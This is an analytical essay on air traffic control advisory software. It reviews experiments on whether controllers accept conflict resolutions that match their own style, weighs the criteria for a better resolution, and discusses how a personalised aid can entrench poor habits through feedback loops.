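# Matching human style versus offering better solutions in decision-aiding automation

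## Do controllers accept advisories that match their own solutions more readily?

En-route air traffic controllers handle aircraft cruising between airports, and a large part of their job is spotting and resolving conflicts. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation between two aircraft, which in this airspace is typically 5 nautical miles (nm) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Most conflicts have several workable solutions. The controller can turn either aircraft left or right, or change its speed or altitude, and controllers differ in which option they choose. Software that proposes a specific solution, called an advisory, will therefore often suggest something the controller would not have done.

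Several attempts to bring such software into control rooms failed because controllers would not use it. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn suspected that this was partly because the software and the controllers solved problems differently. They use "strategic conformance" for the degree to which an aid's solution and apparent reasoning match those of its user, and call an advisory "conformal" when it matches the user's own way of solving the problem. (The statistical method called conformal prediction is unrelated.) All three have worked on two fairly large experiments with controllers. In the earlier one, MUFASA, controllers accepted conformal advisories clearly more often. In the later one, MAHALO, the effect went in different directions at different sites.

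### The MUFASA replays

Earlier projects that tried to give controller-like advice could not guarantee that the machine's solution resembled what a given controller would do. MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation, SESAR being the European programme to modernise air traffic management) avoided this problem by replacing the conflict-solving algorithm with recordings. The researchers recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand and later replayed the solutions to them as the output of an automated aid. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported the main result, and *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) is the journal article on the work. The details below come from Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017).

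Sixteen controllers from the Shannon en-route centre in Ireland took part. Westin's summary describes them as experienced, but they averaged 31 years of age and 2.5 years of experience, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower.

In the first week the controllers worked without any aid. Each scenario lasted two minutes at four times real speed, in a square sector 50 nm on a side, and contained one planted conflict between two aircraft among distractors. Every aircraft flew at the same level, and controllers could resolve the conflict only by changing heading or speed. Clicking on an aircraft opened the Solution Space Diagram, a ring around its symbol that marked headings leading to a conflict in yellow or red. The researchers made the sixteen scenarios from four originals, rotating the traffic picture and renaming the waypoints to produce three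 more versions of each, so that a controller would meet the same conflict four times without noticing.

Westin and his colleagues then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. For each controller, they prepared eight conformal advisories from that controller's own solutions and eight nonconformal ones, each from a colleague's different but workable solution to the same conflict. A solution counted as different if the colleague chose a different aircraft, a different type and direction of clearance (such as a left turn instead of a speed reduction), or both.

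The same controllers came back in the final week and handled the traffic again, now with what they took to be an automated aid. An orange line or ring on the diagram showed the proposed heading or speed, a beep sounded, and the controller had fifteen seconds to accept or reject. If the time ran out, the software did nothing under one rule and carried out the advisory under the other. Controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two rules hardly differed in practice, and Westin pooled the results. The 512 advisories come to 32 per controller, presumably the set of sixteen under each rule. Beforehand, the researchers told the controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict but not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to find their own preferred solutions. In the debriefs, controllers said they had not recognised any replay as their own.

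| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standardised, 0 = average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Mean response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

If conformance had no effect, the probability (p) of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be only .005 for acceptance, .001 for agreement and .007 for overall response time. The gap in acceptance was 18 percentage points, or about 47 advisories out of 256.

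Traffic had an effect of nearly the same size, and I think it deserves as much attention as the main result. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busy scenarios and 57.0% in the quiet ones (p = .004).

Westin's explanation is that under time pressure controllers stop evaluating early and accept the solution offered. The agreement ratings fit this. A colleague's solution scored close to average in busy traffic (−0.01) and far below it in quiet traffic (−0.46), when controllers had time to evaluate it properly, although this interaction is not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .095). Some of the acceptance in the table is therefore probably due to haste.

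It is hard to draw design lessons from MUFASA because nobody established whether the colleague's solution, which was different and safe, was better or worse than the controller's own. Westin acknowledges that some solutions would have been better than others by a criterion such as shortest detour, but he did not score them. A controller who rejected a colleague's clumsy solution and did something neater was therefore counted as a case of poor acceptance. The simulator did keep a running performance score, but this was meant to motivate participants and stop them recognising the scenarios, and Westin did not analyse it. So the 18 points measure a preference for familiar solutions, which may or may not have been better than the alternatives.

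### Why controllers turned down their own solutions

Controllers rejected about a quarter of the conformal advisories, which replayed their own earlier solutions. Westin counts 64 rejections out of 256. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page on the follow-up project, gives 61, or 23.8%, which would put acceptance at 76.2%. The thesis figure is safer because it agrees with Westin's own total of 337 accepted advisories.

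Westin expected controllers to reject a colleague's solution quickly, because a bad match should be easy to see, but they took longer to reject a colleague's advisory than one of their own. He suggests that some of the "own" solutions no longer reflected how the controllers would solve the conflict. They may have learned from the earlier session, or solved the conflict inconsistently, and remembered that attempt as a poor one.

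Controllers might instead have resisted automation, resisted advice from anyone, or not understood what the display was proposing. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with five experienced controllers and nine trainees, all Swedish. They kept most of MUFASA's method but fixed some problems. The simulation ran at twice real speed instead of four times, and the planted conflict was a right-angle crossing with no obvious solution. Each participant solved it by hand four times, and the researchers derived the conformal advisory from the pattern across those attempts, whereas MUFASA had relied more on exact copies.

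The five experienced controllers saw some advisories labelled as coming from another controller and others labelled as coming from automation. They accepted 19 of 20, rejecting only a conformal advisory labelled as automation. Because they accepted nearly all the advisories, the experiment could not detect an effect of the label or of conformance, and the researchers rightly ran no significance tests. On a questionnaire afterwards, the controllers slightly favoured the human adviser, most of all when asked whose solutions were more like their own, even though the solutions were identical under both labels. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One commented that there had been no reason to distrust the suggestions. They were also approach controllers, who handle traffic near airports, working a simulated en-route sector, which may have made them more willing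 to accept advisories.

The nine trainees worked with two versions of the display. One showed the safe headings for the aircraft's current speed only, and the other showed them for the whole range of speeds, which made it easier to see which aircraft was causing the problem. Trainees preferred the richer display and said it helped them understand the advice, but they accepted the same share of advisories with both. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of 18 nonconformal ones (66.7%). Westin and colleagues present this as a replication of the MUFASA result, but that claim is too strong, because the difference was only two advisories and was not statistically significant (p = .896).

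The follow-up did show that whether controllers have a consistent solution of their own depends heavily on how "the same way" is defined. Ten of the fourteen participants solved the conflict the same way all four times on at least one of four definitions, and everyone did so at least three times on some definition. Only three reliably picked the same aircraft and turned it right, but eleven were reliable about whether the aircraft they moved passed behind the other one (seven) or in front of it (four). Westin's thesis, which pooled the manual solutions from all his experiments, similarly concluded that controllers are consistent in their broad plan but inconsistent in whether they turn left or right and by how many degrees.

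An advisory has to specify the very details on which controllers are inconsistent. A MUFASA replay gave a particular aircraft a particular heading or speed, so it could easily differ from what the same controller would want three weeks later, even if it followed the same broad plan. Inconsistency is therefore the most likely cause of the rejections, although the evidence is indirect, and Westin and colleagues claim only that it could have been the cause. They also note that MUFASA's conformal advisories were a mixture of exact copies and averaged patterns, so the often-repeated finding that controllers rejected their own previous solutions is not literally true in every case.

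### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

Replays only work for conflicts the controller has already solved, so a usable aid needs a model that can handle new ones. MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), an EU-funded project that finished in November 2022, set out to build one with machine learning. It also added the comparison that MUFASA lacked, advice from a system designed to meet a stated objective without regard to controllers' habits. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

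Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden. The researchers discarded two sets of faulty data, leaving eighteen Italians and fourteen Swedes. The Italians averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedes 16.5, much more than the controllers at Shannon.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios that were each presented six times in disguised form. The researchers used these recordings to build two kinds of model for generating advice. The group model, a neural network that took images of the Solution Space Diagram as input, learned to reproduce the solutions of the controllers as a group. The researchers had planned to train the same network on each person's data to make the personal models, but there was too little data for that to work. They instead built each controller's model from whatever regularities they could find in that person's repeated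 solutions. A third, optimised model learned by trial and error to avoid losses of separation while keeping detours short, and was not trained on any controller's solutions.

Four to six weeks later the same controllers returned. A software agent now did the routine work, such as accepting and handing over flights, and proposed a heading change for the planted conflict. The experiment used two of the six scenarios, one in which the aircraft converged at 68 degrees and one in which they converged at 134 degrees, closer to head-on. Advice from each of the three models was shown with three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, the line plus the diagram, or both plus a text stating the advisory's target closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two aircraft would reach. Each controller completed eighteen runs, one for each of the nine combinations in each scenario.

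"Acceptance" here covers more than MUFASA's yes or no. Controllers could take the advisory as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level instead. Only the Swedes could reject it outright. Right after responding, with the simulation paused, controllers rated how far they agreed with the advisory, whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have, and whether they understood why. The researchers also measured how far the controller's final solution moved the CPA from the advised one, which is useful because it records what controllers did rather than what they said.

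| Site and conflict angle | Target CPA of optimised advisory | Agreement ratings | Average change controllers made to the advised CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nm | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54 nm, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nm | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nm | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70 nm, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
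| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nm | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

In the Italian 68-degree scenario, controllers generally accepted the optimised advisories unchanged but tended to adjust the personal and group ones slightly, though no pairwise comparison of acceptance reached significance. They also rated the optimised advisories as closer than the personal ones to their own preferences, and this difference was significant when they saw only the heading line (p = .005). Taken at face value, this means the personal models failed to match the individual preferences they were built to capture.

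The other Italian scenario produced few clear results. As explanations got fuller, agreement with group advisories rose, while agreement with personal and optimised advisories fell. Workload ratings rose slightly from personal to optimised advice, but no pairwise difference was significant.

The Swedish results partly resembled MUFASA's. In the 68-degree scenario, controllers generally accepted personal advisories unchanged and responded to them faster than to group advisories (p = .003). Group advisories did worst. Controllers gave the optimised advisories much higher agreement ratings than the group ones but often changed them, by about 2 nm on average, so a controller who agrees with an advisory may still not carry it out as given. In the 134-degree scenario, controllers agreed least with the optimised advisories, by a wide margin (p < .001 against both alternatives), and changed them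 the most.

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps make an AI advisory system more acceptable. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's summary on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, describes an effect that was "not in a uniform direction", which fits the data better.

Part of the explanation is that the personal models were weak. Each was based on six examples of a conflict, and all but a few very consistent controllers varied across the six in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. The MUFASA follow-up had the same problem. Every advisory also resolved the conflict with a single instruction to one aircraft, as CORDIS notes, so none could match the style of a controller who likes to turn both aircraft slightly. The Swedish group model had another problem, which Westin and colleagues do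 not discuss. Its training set combined 1,296 solutions from both countries, and the Italian model had used 720. If all 720 were included, more than half of the Swedish group model's training data was Italian.

The optimised advice also differed between the two sites because the researchers gave the learning system different options. In Italy, it appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, recommended a turn of about 15 degrees and targeted a tighter CPA than most of the personal models. In Sweden, it appeared 96 to 114 seconds in and targeted a CPA of about 10.5 nm, roughly twice the legal minimum. A comparison between the countries therefore can't distinguish the effects of nationality, the model, the timing and the presence of a reject button, so the researchers sensibly analysed the two sites separately.

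Their main explanation is the closest point of approach (CPA). Some controllers habitually leave smaller margins than others, so the researchers split each site's controllers into halves by how close their average margin in the manual session was to the one the optimised advisory aimed for. The closer half tended to respond better. In the Italian 134-degree scenario with the fullest explanation, the closer half made a median change of 0 nm to the advised CPA and the farther half 2.57 nm (p < .001). In the matching Swedish scenario, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nm. This would also help explain why the explanations given with the advisories surprisingly had no reliable overall effect and, if anything, seemed to make responses worse, since a text that states the target distance lets a controller with different habits see the disagreement at once.

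This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers made the split after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four combinations of site and scenario allow 84 comparisons between the halves, and 11 of these reached p ≤ .05. About four would do so by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Ten of the 11 favour the closer half. The exception is the Italian 68-degree scenario with the bare heading line, where the farther half agreed more.

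The CPA also cannot explain why Swedish controllers agreed with the optimised advice in one scenario and disliked it in the other. The advice had almost the same target CPA in both, 10.7 and 10.5 nm, and came late in both. Something else about the solutions must have mattered too, perhaps which aircraft turned and which way.

A simpler reading of MAHALO is that controllers agreed with advisories that looked like their own way of working, whichever model had produced them. In all three cells where agreement differed between the models, the kinds of advice that scored high on agreement also scored high on similarity to the controller's own solution, with the optimised advisories on top in Italy and the personal ones near the top in Sweden. This reading would preserve the MUFASA finding, but "personal" would then depend on the user's perception. However, the same person gave both ratings within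 seconds of each other, and somebody who has just decided that an advisory is good may well add that they would have done the same.

None of MAHALO's measures shows whether the traffic was better off. In the 134-degree scenario, for instance, Swedish controllers tended to reduce the wide margin that the optimised advisory proposed. That may have saved the aircraft some distance or removed a useful buffer, and the change in CPA doesn't show which.

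## What would make a different solution better?

Whether the Swedish controllers were right to narrow the optimised advisory's margin depends on what a good solution achieves. A turn affects the crews and passengers of both aircraft, the airline that pays for the fuel, the controller who watches the result, and the colleague who takes over the aircraft at the sector boundary, and they want different things from it.

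### Criteria that pull against each other

The most obvious criterion is the separation margin, meaning the distance a solution leaves between aircraft at their closest point of approach (CPA). A wider margin adds to the distance flown because it takes a bigger or earlier turn. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) measured this trade-off by running a route-finding program on random traffic in the Delta sector, a block of Dutch airspace. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the priority of separation relative to delay. At 0, the program looks for the path with the least delay that keeps 5 nm of separation, so the path may pass another aircraft at barely more than that minimum. With two aircraft in the sector, raising the weight increased both average separation and average delay. With 20 aircraft at one level, the benefit was much smaller, because the program found no conflict-free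 path for some of them and left those on their original, conflicting routes.

Margins also protect against wrong forecasts. The program of Zou and colleagues assumes that aircraft turn instantly and fly exactly as predicted. To compensate, they suggest adding a buffer to the separation minimum, though they accept that this may increase delay. They also note that controllers already use their own buffers.

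The useful size of the buffer depends on the geometry of the encounter. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) compares two rules when the data on aircraft positions and speeds contain errors. One pushes the aircraft far apart at the closest point of approach, and it kept them safely separated. The other makes the smallest change of velocity, and it often failed when the aircraft were closing on each other slowly. But when the headings differed widely, aircraft ended up much farther apart than required, and a slightly lower target would have shortened the detours while still preventing an acceptable share of losses of separation.

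Workload can also change which solution is better. Zou and colleagues let each rerouted aircraft have up to five turning points, then repeated the test with only one. The program failed to find a conflict-free path much more often with one, but each additional turning point gives the controller more to check and the pilot more to fly. Frequent intervention also adds to pilots' workload and can make passengers uncomfortable, according to *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025).

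An unfamiliar solution can take extra work to evaluate. According to CORDIS, a controller who receives an advisory has to process it and compare it with the plan he or she would have made anyway, so advice meant to reduce work can increase it. Workload is also hard to measure. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) lists several ways to estimate it from the traffic picture and notes that even the widely used "dynamic density" measures have limitations.

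A solution can also be better because of its effect on the next sector. MAHALO instructed controllers to get each aircraft to its planned exit point at its planned level, and to treat this as being as important as separation. A controller who sends an aircraft over the boundary late, or still off its route, leaves part of the problem to a colleague. In dense airspace, one inefficient resolution can set off a chain of delays.

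Within a single sector, too, the best path for one flight can be a poor one for the traffic as a whole. Zou and colleagues planned one aircraft at a time, with each new aircraft avoiding the paths already chosen. When an aircraft failed to find a new route and stayed on its old one, it sometimes seems to have made routing easier for later aircraft.

Some of what controllers value is hard to score. They expect tidy headings and standard flows, and *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes optimisers whose paths satisfy every mathematical constraint but look erratic to controllers and are awkward to express in standard radio phrases. Instructions that are hard to say are also easy to mishear, so this preference may not be only a matter of taste. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses the scoring problem by having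 human experts assess software agents, using an adapted version of the basic course that NATS, the British air traffic service, gives its trainees.

### One conflict, three turns

An example with invented numbers shows how the criteria conflict. Two aircraft fly at the same level and speed on tracks that cross at right angles. Both will reach the crossing at the same moment, so their closest point of approach (CPA) would be 0 if neither turned. One turns and passes behind the other.

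Suppose it turns by an angle θ when both aircraft are d nautical miles from the crossing. At that moment they are √2 × d apart, and because they fly equally fast, the turn swings the direction of their relative motion by exactly half of θ. This gives

CPA = √2 × d × sin(θ/2).

A small early turn and a large late turn can therefore produce almost the same margin. To return to its route, the aircraft turns back by twice the original angle at the CPA and flies a second leg that mirrors the first. If each leg has length L, the detour adds 2L × (1 − cos θ). The legs here are 55.2, 35.3 and 15.8 nm long.

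| Turn | Distance to crossing | Time to crossing at 450 knots | CPA on the new heading | Extra distance | CPA after turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 60 nm | 8 min | 7.4 nm | 1.7 nm | 7.3 nm |
| 15° | 40 nm | 5 min 20 s | 7.4 nm | 2.4 nm | 7.1 nm |
| 30° | 20 nm | 2 min 40 s | 7.3 nm | 4.2 nm | 6.3 nm |

The last column is smaller because the turn back brings the aircraft slightly closer together again, and a sharper turn brings them closer still. The earliest turn is best on both distance and margin. The latest turn adds two and a half times as much distance and leaves a mile less margin.

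A controller who turns aircraft late has more information, because forecasts improve as the aircraft approach and some predicted conflicts disappear without any help. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the error in a forecast CPA is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a nautical mile for each minute of look-ahead. Eight minutes out, the standard deviation is 4 nm, and about 21% of conflicts with a forecast CPA of 0 would clear by more than 5 nm if the controller did nothing. That share falls to 6% at 5 minutes 20 seconds and to practically zero at 2 minutes 40 seconds.

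An early turn is also more likely to need correcting. Its 7.4 nm is only a forecast, and the actual distance on the new heading would be below 5 nm in about 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the late turn. A controller who waits therefore issues fewer unnecessary instructions and has fewer to correct.

Waiting doesn't save fuel in this case. The late detour adds 4.2 nm and the early one 1.7 nm, so waiting would reduce the average distance flown only if more than about 60% of the predicted conflicts disappeared. Waiting also leaves little time if anything goes wrong. At 450 knots, the late turn comes about 2 minutes 12 seconds before the aircraft would lose separation, close to the two minutes that Zou and colleagues give as the typical warning time of the short-term conflict alert, the alarm for imminent conflicts.

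### What MAHALO's optimised model optimised

MAHALO's optimised model also made the same two choices, when to turn and how much room to leave. The headings came from a geometric rule called modified voltage potential, which treats aircraft rather like electric charges, with other aircraft repelling the one being steered and its destination attracting it. The same rule kept aircraft safely apart under navigation errors in the comparison above. Before it can produce a heading, somebody has to set the target separation and how far ahead to check for conflicts.

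In MAHALO, a learning agent decided which solution was better using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries options, receives a score for each result, and gradually estimates which option scores best in each situation. The score penalised losses of separation and deviations from the flight path. Westin and colleagues do not give the relative size of the two penalties, and they do not mention controller workload or the next sector when describing the score.

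The agent pursued the same objective at both sites, but it aimed for about 7 nm in Italy and 10.5 nm in Sweden because its options differed, including the look-ahead times and CPAs it could choose. The Swedish targets look odd by the agent's own score, since both distances avoid a loss of separation and the wider one adds more to the flight. In the crossing example, widening the separation from 7.4 to 10.5 nm with a turn at 40 nm increases the turn from 15 to 21 degrees and the added distance from 2.4 to 4.6 nm. Most likely, the Swedish options left out the settings the agent would otherwise have chosen, though Westin and colleagues do not list the options. "Optimised" in MAHALO means the best of the available options on two criteria, so a controller who found 10.5 nm excessive may have been right.

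### How a model of a person can beat the person

A decision aid can improve on its user without a new objective. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists found that a simple formula fitted to someone's past judgements often made better decisions than that person did. They called this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguishes bootstrapping, which uses only the person's judgements, from actuarial modelling, which fits the formula to actual outcomes.

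Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when such a model should be more accurate than the person it models and tested the idea on clinicians making diagnoses. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians, even when Goldberg built the models from a small set of cases and tested both on new ones. The models' advantage therefore did not come merely from fitting the cases used to build them.

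This is because people have a rule of their own but apply it inconsistently. Two identical cases can get different answers when the judge is tired or has just seen something alarming. The formula applies the judge's rule the same way every time.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, put numbers on this with an equation known as the lens model:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

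Here r is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth. Re is how well a linear formula can predict the truth from the available information, and Rs is how well a linear formula can predict the person, a measure of consistency. G is how closely the two formulas agree, and so how good the person's rule is. C reflects what the person knows that a linear formula misses. If the formula that predicts the person replaces them, Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and accuracy is G × Re.

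Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and models of their judgements would have reached 0.64. The 0.64 was calculated from the equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only a test on new cases can properly establish a model's accuracy. Kaufmann (2016) reports in a talk that linear models outperform both novice and expert judges, and that earlier meta-analyses underestimated this advantage because they did not correct for flaws in the original studies.

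In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the advantage was larger when judges were inconsistent, when the task was predictable, and when the experimenter gave them the relevant information. It was smaller when judges were experts or had to find the information themselves. Experts seem to use information that a linear formula leaves out, since their average C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices.

Controllers are experts who find their own information on a busy screen, so a formula that copies their judgments should improve on them by less than these averages suggest. But Westin found them inconsistent about turn direction and exact heading, and the formula could remove that variation.

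A successful copy is also weak evidence that the person copied has good judgment. Dawes found that linear formulas with random weights beat real judges too, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. He later reviewed the evidence in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), where "improper" means that nobody chose the weights to fit the outcome. Much of a bootstrapping model's contribution is therefore consistency, and the judge's particular way of weighing information may add little.

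A consistent copy does nothing about a habit that is wrong on average. Take a controller whose margins average 10 nm with a standard deviation of 2 nm, in a situation where 7 nm would be best. (These figures are illustrative too.) The mean squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance:

- For the controller, it is 3² + 2² = 13.
- For a perfect copy of the controller's average habit, it is 3² + 0 = 9.
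- For advice that always aims for 7 nm, it is 0.

The copy removes the 4 that comes from inconsistency but keeps the 9 that comes from bias, which only advice that departs from the controller's habit can reduce. This bias would not show up in the correlations used in the lens model research, because the answers of a judge who always adds 3 nm to the truth still correlate perfectly with it.

The calculation treats bias and inconsistency as separate faults, but in a controller they may be connected. If margins vary normally with a standard deviation of 2 nm, a controller who aims for 10 nm falls below the 5 nm minimum about 0.6% of the time. The same controller aiming for 7 nm would fall below it about 16% of the time. The wide margin is therefore a sensible precaution for this controller, and 7 nm is the best target only for a person or system that can achieve it consistently. Advising the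 controller to aim for 7 nm would be a mistake if their margins still varied as much.

Squared error treats 3 nm too much separation and 3 nm too little as equally bad. Karelaia and Hogarth list this as a limitation of their method, and it is clearly wrong in air traffic control. An aid that copies a controller's average separation also copies the extra distance the controller leaves to allow for their own variation, which the aid doesn't have. Some of that distance may still be needed to cover forecast errors.

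### When "better" has an answer

Sometimes one solution is better regardless of anyone's preferences. A solution that breaks the separation minimum is worse than one that keeps it, and a solution that does at least as well on every criterion and better on one is an improvement for everybody. With perfect forecasts, the 10-degree turn in the crossing example would be such an improvement, because the aircraft would fly less distance, have more room, and need no more instructions than with the 30-degree turn. A controller who still preferred the later 30-degree turn would be making a mistake.

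With imperfect forecasts, the early turn is no longer better on every measure. The disagreement is then partly about how often a conflict predicted eight minutes ahead disappears, which recorded flights can show, and partly about how many miles of extra flying are worth one avoided instruction, which traffic data can't settle.

Westin and colleagues think much of what makes a solution better is for the controller to judge. They argue that in time-critical work, what counts as optimal is subjective, and performance depends more on whether the operator can cope and avoid peaks of workload. They see little reason to personalise where the objectives are unambiguous or where operators agree. Zou and colleagues similarly propose that controllers set the weight between separation and delay to suit their preferences.

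The opposing view is that the controller is only one of the people affected. Airlines pay for the detour and passengers carry the risk, so the organisation that runs the airspace should decide how many extra miles are worth flying to save the controller an instruction. That standard would again settle which solution is better, and a controller's choice that conflicts with it would be an error that an aid should point out.

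The case for following a controller's preference is strong on workload but much weaker on separation margins. One controller may be able to supervise a solution at a glance while a colleague needs several looks, so the same advisory can be better for one than for the other. When a controller habitually leaves 10 nm, the extra room may cover forecast error, the controller's own variability, or nothing in particular. Comparing recorded forecasts with what the aircraft then did would do much to show which.

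## Does a matching aid entrench poor or idiosyncratic habits?

A controller who habitually leaves 10 nm between aircraft gets little feedback on whether the extra room helps. Too small a margin sets off an alarm, but the airline bears the cost of too large a margin, and the controller may never hear of it. An aid that proposes 10 nm because the controller prefers it does not supply that feedback, and it may make the habit seem better justified than it is.

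Developers knew of this problem before anyone used the term "strategic conformance". In 2002 Kirwan and Flynn reviewed the literature for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, which was planning CORA, an aid that would draw on controllers' own strategies. Westin's thesis reproduces their arguments for and against such an aid.

| For building on controllers' strategies | Against |
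|---|---|
| An aid that behaves like a good controller makes reasonable suggestions, which fosters trust and acceptance | If the solutions come from controllers' strategies, automation has no advantage |
| Controllers can quickly see why the aid proposed a solution | If controllers differ too much, no single strategy suits them all |
| The strategies have stood the test of time | Experts struggle to explain what they do, so their strategies are hard to collect |
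| Controllers can tell more easily when something has gone wrong | The aid will make the same mistakes as the controller |

Most of the arguments for a matching aid concern how readily controllers will accept and understand it. Only one, that human strategies have stood the test of time, concerns whether its solutions are good, and that argument is stronger for strategies shared by a whole profession than for one person's habits. Mogford and colleagues, cited in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, suggested that a controller's work style may come from training and from the instructor's style.

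People may also outgrow some habits. In the follow-up to MUFASA, four of the nine trainees consistently moved both aircraft to resolve the conflict, while none of the five experienced controllers did. These groups are tiny and have different backgrounds, so experience may not be the reason. But an aid that learned from those trainees would have kept proposing a method they might otherwise have dropped. Trainees also used more speed changes, and more combinations of speed and heading, when they had the richer of the two displays, so part of what an aid records as personal style is an effect of the display.

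Personal models address the objection that controllers differ, but they strengthen the objection that a matching aid copies controllers' mistakes. Pooling many controllers' solutions cancels some of the individual quirks that a personal model keeps.

### Westin's replies

Westin responds to this criticism by first proposing that designers identify poor strategies, remove them and build the aid on best practice. His examples include turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one and dealing with conflicts one pair at a time. Research on cars gives this proposal some support. Goodrich and Boer modelled a cruise control on skilled driving, and Westin reports that drivers trusted it more, noticed its limits better and drove more safely.

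It is hard to decide what counts as best practice. Another of Westin's examples is the tendency to keep more separation than the rules require, which is the habit in dispute for the controller who leaves 10 nm. Choosing which habits to keep requires a standard independent of the habits. CORA's developers faced the same issue. EUROCONTROL's *Conflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003), a set of slides on the planned tests, lists a comparison between showing resolutions in a fixed order by type and ranking them by a "quality-index". When a controller's habit fails the standard, the aid has to propose something else and so no longer matches the controller. Removing poor practice is sensible, but it limits strategic conformance more than it defends it.

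Westin's second reply is that an aid still saves time when it suggests a solution the controller would have found anyway. It does repetitive work quickly and reliably, so the controller can attend to something more pressing. This is a good answer to the charge that automation has no advantage, but it doesn't address poor habits, which the controller can now carry out with less effort.

He also suggests that an aid could find solutions in the controller's style that the controller had not foreseen. How much this helps depends on what "style" covers. If it means passing behind the other aircraft, the aid can choose a better moment and margin, but if it includes the 10 nm, the aid can change very little. Westin found controllers consistent about the broad plan but inconsistent about the details, so the broad definition fits his data better and leaves more room for improvement.

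He also concedes that conformance can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how good the underlying strategy is, so familiar behaviour can hide poor performance.

### How accepted advice becomes evidence

An aid that developers retrain on records of its use could reinforce a habit in both the controller and the model without anyone checking whether the habit is sound. When the controller accepts an advisory that matches the habit, the match seems to confirm that the habit is sound. The software then logs the accepted advisory as another example of how this person solves conflicts, and retraining on that record strengthens the habit in the model.

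Machine learning researchers distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a model feedback loop, in which decisions change the data that developers later use to retrain the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines an individual feedback loop, in which decisions change the person who later supplies the data. A personal aid retrained on accepted advisories could have both. Retraining it only on conflicts that the controller solved unaided would remove the model loop, but past advice might still have influenced those solutions.

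In MUFASA, controllers accepted more than half of the solutions that came from colleagues and differed from their own. Software that treated acceptance as a sign of personal preference would have wrongly logged those solutions as the controller's own. This error would probably be worst in busy traffic, when controllers accepted more suggestions of every kind.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the loop does to the controller. Suppose that each accepted advisory moves the controller's preferred margin 20% of the way toward the advised one:

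new preference = old preference + 0.2 × (advice − old preference)

The controller starts at 10 nm, the better margin is 7 nm, and the controller accepts every advisory.

| What the aid advises | Start | After 7 advisories | After 14 | After 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's present preference | 10.0 nm | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Halfway from the present preference to 7 nm | 10.0 nm | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
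| A fixed 10.8 nm, from a poor estimate of the preference | 10.0 nm | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

A fully matching aid changes nothing, because it advises what the controller would already do. If the controller moves 20% of the way toward each accepted advisory, an aid that advises halfway between the controller's solution and the better one closes a tenth of the remaining gap each time. About seven accepted advisories then halve the gap (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real controllers would reject some of the advice, so halving the gap would take more advisories in total.

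The bottom row is the more worrying one for a personal model. If a controller's margins vary with a standard deviation of 2 nm and the developers have six examples, as in MAHALO, the estimated average will typically be off by about 0.8 nm (2/√6). The controller then drifts toward the mistaken estimate until it becomes a habit, which makes the model look accurate.

Retraining hides the problem further. Suppose the developers average the six manual margins together with every accepted advisory. Each advisory equals the average, so adding it leaves the average unchanged and reduces the spread. After 18 accepted advisories, the standard deviation has fallen from 2 nm to 1 nm, because the same total of squared deviations is now divided among 24 cases instead of 6. Anyone inspecting the log would think the controller had firm and consistent preferences.

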